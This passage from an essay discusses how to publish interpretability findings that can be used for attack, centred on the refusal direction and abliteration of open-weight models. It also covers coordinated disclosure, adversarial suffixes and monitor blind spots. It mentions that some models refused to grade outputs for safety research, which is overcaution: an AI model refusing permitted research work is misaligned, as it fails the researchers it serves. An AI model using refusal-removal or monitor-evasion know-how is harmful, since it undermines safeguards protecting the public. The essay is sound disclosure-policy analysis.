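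How much this matters depends on what the modified models can do. Young cites an experiment in which removing one direction raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, while its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues described the risk from models of the time as relatively low but warned that it could soon become significant. The same number of additional users matters more with GLM-5.3, which can write working exploits, than it did with Llama 2.

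## How to publish findings that can also be used for attack

When Arditi and colleagues decided to publish the refusal direction, no one could know how many people would use it. Other researchers will face the same decision about stronger models. They can publish all, part or none of a finding, and they can warn the developers of the affected models first.

### Arguments for openness

Defenders need to know about an attack to prepare for it. Three of the defences against abliteration, ReFAT, decoys and INSEP, build on the published refusal direction, and their designers tested them against published attacks. Publishing also lets other researchers find mistakes. Other groups extended the original experiments and found that the claim that a single direction controls refusal was too strong.

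Secrecy also achieves little if attackers would soon make the same discovery themselves. Several groups were close to a way of removing refusal by 2024, which gives this argument some support, but attackers differ in skill. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not skilled enough to have made it. A government agency with its own researchers is above this zone, and someone who can't run the software is below it. The hobbyists who took up abliteration were inside it. A researcher who asks only whether the most capable attackers already know something will overlook the people who gain most from publication.

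Arditi and colleagues also argued that policymakers need evidence of how weak current safeguards are. A legislator who believes that safety training makes an open-weight model safe may permit releases that should worry them. The developer has little reason to correct this mistake, but an independent demonstration can correct it. This is a good argument for publishing the result, but a weaker one for publishing everything, because legislators don't need a working program to know that someone can remove a model's refusals for less than $5.

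Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) begin *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* with several further reasons to keep interpretability research open. Making advanced AI safe is probably too hard for a few groups working separately. Newcomers seldom see documents that circulate privately, and researchers check their work more carefully when they expect strangers to read it. A commenter on the post quoted the writer 1a3orn, who compared interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which improved because many people used them and made small changes. 1a3orn would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then easily look inside their models.

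### Arguments for restraint

Hobbhahn and Chan nevertheless recommended caution. They worried less about jailbreaks and other misuse than about developers using a better understanding of neural networks to build more capable models before anyone knew how to make those models safe. Two recent papers on improving AI models had cited Anthropic's interpretability research as a core motivation. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one of the two authors recalled that concern about H3, a new design for language models, had helped prompt the post, but played down H3's importance as evidence for either side.

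They proposed sharing findings that might make AI much more capable with a few trusted people and organisations first, and sharing findings with little such potential with everyone. They considered fundamental insights into neural networks the riskiest, detection methods such as probes less risky, and further examples of a known kind of finding hardly risky at all. They also expected a few publications to cause most of the harm, so a researcher whose first five papers did no damage shouldn't assume that the sixth will be harmless.

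By these criteria, the refusal direction would have looked safe to publish, because it doesn't help anyone build a more capable model. Choosing a small audience would not have contained it either. Arditi and his co-authors first described it in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and hobbyists were using the method within weeks. Hobbhahn and Chan had ranked that forum below preprints and conferences in readership, though they warned that a post there could still go viral.

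One commenter on the 2023 post doubted that anyone could sort findings in this way. They thought the understanding needed to make a network safe is largely the same as that needed to make it more powerful, just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide into one part for reactors and another for bombs. The objection applies even more strongly to misuse, because the same experiment shows both what makes a model refuse and how to stop it refusing.

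Other people wanted interpretability research to be private by default. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contributed to the post and described his ideal as a large community that would share its work freely among its members, keep it from everyone else and promise not to use it to build stronger models. He admitted that creating one would take "magic coordination powers". James Payor, another participant in the discussion, favoured keeping most work inside a single research group, for lack of a better option. The most concrete alternative was a preprint site where authors choose their readers, who would sign an agreement about how they may use the work.

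A large private community would struggle to keep a simple attack secret. If each of 50 members has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Leaking a vague insight might do little harm, because outsiders would need a lot of help to use it. But the whole refusal direction method fits into a few sentences, so outsiders could use it if it leaked. While the attack stayed secret, developers and researchers outside the community could not work on defences.

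Stephen Casper and Neel Nanda, who also gave their opinions for the post, thought researchers should ask these questions earlier. Casper suggested that people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish. Nanda made a similar point, though he strongly favoured open interpretability research in general. About a year later, Nanda supervised the project that found the refusal direction. This may be consistent with his view, because the team expected the work to teach them a lot about models and do little harm. But it shows that choosing safer projects requires the same difficult predictions as deciding what to publish.

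### A position between the two

Barez and colleagues take a middle position in their November 2026 survey. They regard malicious use of interpretability as a current risk, and their examples go beyond attacks on refusal. Methods for editing a model's knowledge, for instance, can insert false information as easily as they can correct errors. They advise researchers to consider the harm a detailed analysis of safety-critical behaviour could do, and sometimes to leave it unpublished. They also advise researchers who discover how a deployed model fails to work with its developer to fix the problem before publishing.

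However, Barez and colleagues don't want to restrict interpretability research itself. They argue that outside scrutiny finds failures that would otherwise stay hidden, and that better understanding of complex systems has often helped both attackers and defenders. They also published software notebooks that reproduce key findings from the field. They therefore support openness about general methods and care with specific weaknesses.

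This is sensible, but Barez and colleagues don't give a test for when an analysis is too harmful to publish. Working with a developer to fix a problem also assumes that the developer can fix it.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

The advice to work with developers comes from computer security. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program first tells its maker in private. The two agree on a publication date, the maker writes a patch, and users install it. The researcher then publishes the details so other programmers can learn from the mistake. The deadline matters because a company that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has less reason to fix it.

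Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this usually works. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely. Many programs then update themselves over the internet, and a website's owner can fix the site for every visitor at once, so the details are much less useful to attackers by the time they are public. Finding a software bug is also normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers may find the flaw on their own, and keeping it secret for longer would not have protected users much.

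Other fields do not have these advantages. In 2003, the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. Owners had no simple remedy short of replacing their master-key systems, since locks can't be updated remotely. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible, but he came from a field where people publish flaws. Both sides were following habits that made sense in their own field.

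### When there is no patch

Shevlane and Dafoe expected many AI attacks to resemble the locks more than the software, mainly because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals who used generated speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone relied on people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and life would be worse if people stopped trusting voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They weighed only security, so a paper that reduces it might still be worth publishing for its scientific value.

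Developers can train their next model to resist abliteration, which removes the refusal direction, though the defences so far are incomplete. They can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. Even an automatic update wouldn't help. People want security patches for their computers because they are the potential victims, but someone who removes a model's refusals is the potential attacker and would keep the old version.

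Delaying publication prevents a larger share of incidents when the developer can fix the flaw. Suppose that publishing a flaw leads to 100 additional incidents a month, and that the developer of a hosted model needs three months to fix it. Publishing immediately leads to 300 incidents, while waiting for the fix leads to none, provided that nobody else finds the flaw. Now suppose the flaw is in an open-weight model that people will use for another two years. Publishing immediately leads to 2,400 incidents, and waiting three months leads to 2,100. The delay prevents the same 300 incidents, but they are only an eighth of the total.

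Coordinated disclosure is also harder to organise for open-weight models. Arditi and colleagues found the same weakness in 13 models from five families, so they would have had to contact several developers in different countries. Companies that run their own copies of those models would also have needed warning, and telling more people makes a warning less private.

A warning can still help a developer who is about to release a new model. The developer could delay the release, test the attack, or decide not to release the weights of a model with dangerous abilities. These steps don't work after the release, so the warning has to arrive before the weights are public, not just before the paper is published.

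A company that hosts a model can add a filter, retrain the model or return to an earlier version, and the change affects every user. Coordinated disclosure therefore suits hosted models much better than models whose weights users can download. A quick fix may not remove the underlying weakness, however. A company can block one jailbreak prompt in a day and remain vulnerable to thousands of similar ones.

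### Releasing some parts and not others

Researchers can also publish a finding in stages or withhold parts of it. OpenAI tried this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It described the model but held back the weights of the larger versions, and called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

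The reactions also borrowed from computer security, according to Shevlane and Dafoe. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. Gokaslan pointed out that the delay before disclosing a software flaw is often only about a month, while OpenAI waited several. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, so that people could study and detect it. The team first gave the largest version's weights only to researchers who asked by email, then published them several months later.

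Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his team later published a model in full, he accepted that it carried dangers but argued that these made openness more important. If an argument for openness applies whether or not a model is dangerous, nobody can use it to decide which models to hold back.

Shevlane and Dafoe propose considering each part of a publication separately, because different parts help different people. A scientific insight is most useful to skilled attackers who nearly had it themselves. Code helps less skilled attackers more, since skilled ones can write their own from the paper. Trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Researchers could also put extra effort into defensive tools and publish those first.

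Shevlane and Dafoe warned that publishing findings without practical tools often leads other people to build them. Abliteration later mostly fit this description. The number of new modified models rose sharply only after someone other than the original researchers turned the method into a simple tool. Leaving out the code may therefore only delay a publication's effect.

Researchers often defend a risky paper by saying that someone else would soon publish the same result, or that it adds little to existing work. Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest, more controversially, that researchers should disregard both arguments and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten papers each cut the remaining cost of an attack by 20%, the final cost is about 11% of the original (0.8¹⁰), even though every author can truthfully call their own contribution small.

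This reasoning is convincing for unpublished results, which the field could agree to withhold, but less so for results that are already public. When Arditi and colleagues published, anyone could already read how to remove refusals by fine-tuning, and no agreement among researchers could have changed that.

### What researchers have done

The best-known case of advance notice is the 2023 paper on adversarial suffixes by Zou, Wang and colleagues. Before publishing, they told the companies whose hosted models they had attacked, and they expected some of the printed examples to stop working as a result. They also wrote that it was unclear how to fix the underlying problem. The notice gave the companies time to block particular suffixes, but it did not protect the open models on which the team had found them, and anyone could still run the search again.

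Arditi and colleagues released their code. Their paper discusses the risk of misuse, but its main text doesn't mention any notice to developers. A conference can do little to contain a finding like this once it is public. The method had been public since April 2024, and the paper appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, that December, so an ethics reviewer's objection would have come months too late to prevent the release.

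NeurIPS requires authors to fill in a checklist, which includes a question about how they have limited the misuse of any high-risk data or models they release. The question doesn't mention methods, so a team that publishes a technique for removing refusal, with code but no modified model, could plausibly answer that it doesn't apply. NeurIPS also uses the checklist to encourage authors to share their code, although reviewers usually can't reject a paper just because it has none.

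A broader question covers harmful effects on society. Under the guidelines, authors should point out any direct path to harmful uses. Suggested remedies include restricting access to a model and publishing defences along with attacks. A paper on removing refusal could be flagged this way, but only if its authors recognise the danger.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studies attention heads that attend to the previous token in small models. Trott answered "No" to the checklist's questions about social impact and safeguards, and rightly explained that data from such an experiment are unlikely to be misused.

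In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) proposed a better way to train sparse autoencoders. They foresaw no direct harm, partly because the method "operates on already-released open-source models". Their conclusion may well be correct, but this reason doesn't support it. Abliteration also operates on public models, which makes it harder to contain. Two papers can't represent a whole field, but they show that researchers can satisfy the checklist with a weak reason as well as a strong one.

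Researchers who deliberately attack models don't always write more about the risk. Agarwal and colleagues used steering to try to break the refusals of eight open-weight models. They acknowledge "dual-use risks" in the abstract and conclusion, but the main text has no section on ethics. It also lists the steering strength that worked best for seven of the models. Other researchers need these values to reproduce the results exactly, but readers can learn which models are weak without them. The audit also showed that safeguards can hinder safety research. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to judge the steered models' answers, so the team used Grok-4 instead.

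何 presents the dispute over modified models as a choice between copying the norms of closed developers and staying more open. Andy Arditi, who is torn about such models, suggested a middle course to Stokel-Walker in November 2026, in which people could legitimately loosen a model's minor restrictions while the important ones stayed in place. That might make the choice less stark, because fewer people would want a tool that removes every restriction. But nobody has yet built safeguards for open weights that reliably allow such selective loosening.

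### A comparison with cryptography

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar decision about weaknesses they had discovered in cryptography and reported to the US government. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

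The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supported careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

Cryptography falls between hosted models and released weights in how easily a flaw can be fixed. If a widely used method of encryption is found to be weak, engineers can replace it, but the change may take years, and an attacker who has stored old messages can still try to read them. Unlike the owners of abliterated models, people who rely on encryption want the replacement, so a period of secrecy is very useful if engineers use it to make the change. Goldwasser's point about other discoverers is a reason to keep that period short, in interpretability as well as cryptography. Secrecy about the refusal direction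 would also have been temporary, but nobody had a comparable replacement to install in the meantime.

### A decision procedure

The following procedure combines these positions but is not an established standard. It consists of four questions a researcher can ask before publishing.

1. Who can act on the finding? The answer should cover attackers at every level of skill, as well as the developers and users who could defend themselves.
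2. Can anyone fix the problem, and would the fix reach the systems that attackers use?
3. What does the finding add to what is already public? Results that other people might publish later don't count.
4. Which parts carry most of the risk, and do defenders need those parts?

If a fix would reach the systems that attackers use, the researcher should report the problem privately and agree on a publication date. If no fix is possible but the finding would help attackers only a little, the researcher can publish it and leave out the parts that mainly save attackers work. The hardest case is when no fix is possible and the finding would help attackers a lot. The researcher should then publish at most that the weakness exists and how serious it is, and share the method only with people working on defences.

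The table applies these questions to two examples.

| Question | Refusal direction in an open-weight model | Trained monitor for a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act on it? | Anyone with the weights; developers, but only in later releases | The company, and attackers who learn what the monitor misses |
| Can anyone fix it? | Not in existing copies | Yes, for every user at once |
| What does it add? | Little for people who can fine-tune, more for hobbyists | Little if it concerns the general design, a lot if it reveals a blind spot |
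| Which parts carry the risk? | Convenient code, tuned settings and modified models | The trained weights, the threshold and prompts that get past the monitor |
| What to publish | The finding, the mathematics and the measurements | The design and error rates at once, and blind spots after a fix |

Under this approach, Arditi and colleagues would still have published their 2024 paper on the refusal direction, because defenders and policymakers needed it. But they would have warned developers who were about to release new models, and offered the code to other researchers on request. This would probably not have prevented abliteration, since a competent programmer can write the code from the equations, but it might have delayed the first modified models by a few weeks.

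The answer could be different for a similar discovery today. Suppose a developer releases a model that can write working exploits, with a defence that withstands fine-tuning and every known form of abliteration. A researcher then finds an internal change that defeats the defence. Nobody can fix the downloaded copies, and attackers have no other way to remove the refusals, so publishing the method would help them far more than publishing the refusal direction did in 2024. The researcher should tell the developer and announce that the defence has failed, but withhold the method. Other developers would then know not to rely on the defence, although they would have to take the researcher's word or ask a trusted third party to check.

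Researchers shouldn't have to decide alone whether and how to publish a finding that could be used for attack. Publication helps their careers, which makes it tempting to underestimate the risk, while the model's developer has reasons to keep an embarrassing flaw quiet. Someone with no stake in the result, such as a government AI safety institute, could review the finding before the preprint appears. This would take time and expertise, so it makes sense only for the few findings that expose a flaw nobody can fix and would add a lot to what attackers can already do.

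The monitor is easier to deal with. As with the probes, the company can publish the design and error rates but should keep the trained weights and threshold private. If an outside researcher finds a type of request that the monitor misses, the company can retrain the monitor or add another check, and the researcher can publish once the change is in place.

The researcher still needs a deadline in case the company does nothing. When the deadline passes, the researcher can describe the blind spot in general terms and report how often it let requests through, without publishing working prompts. Users and regulators would then know about the problem, but an attacker would still have to find a working prompt by testing prompts on a service that can detect failed attempts.
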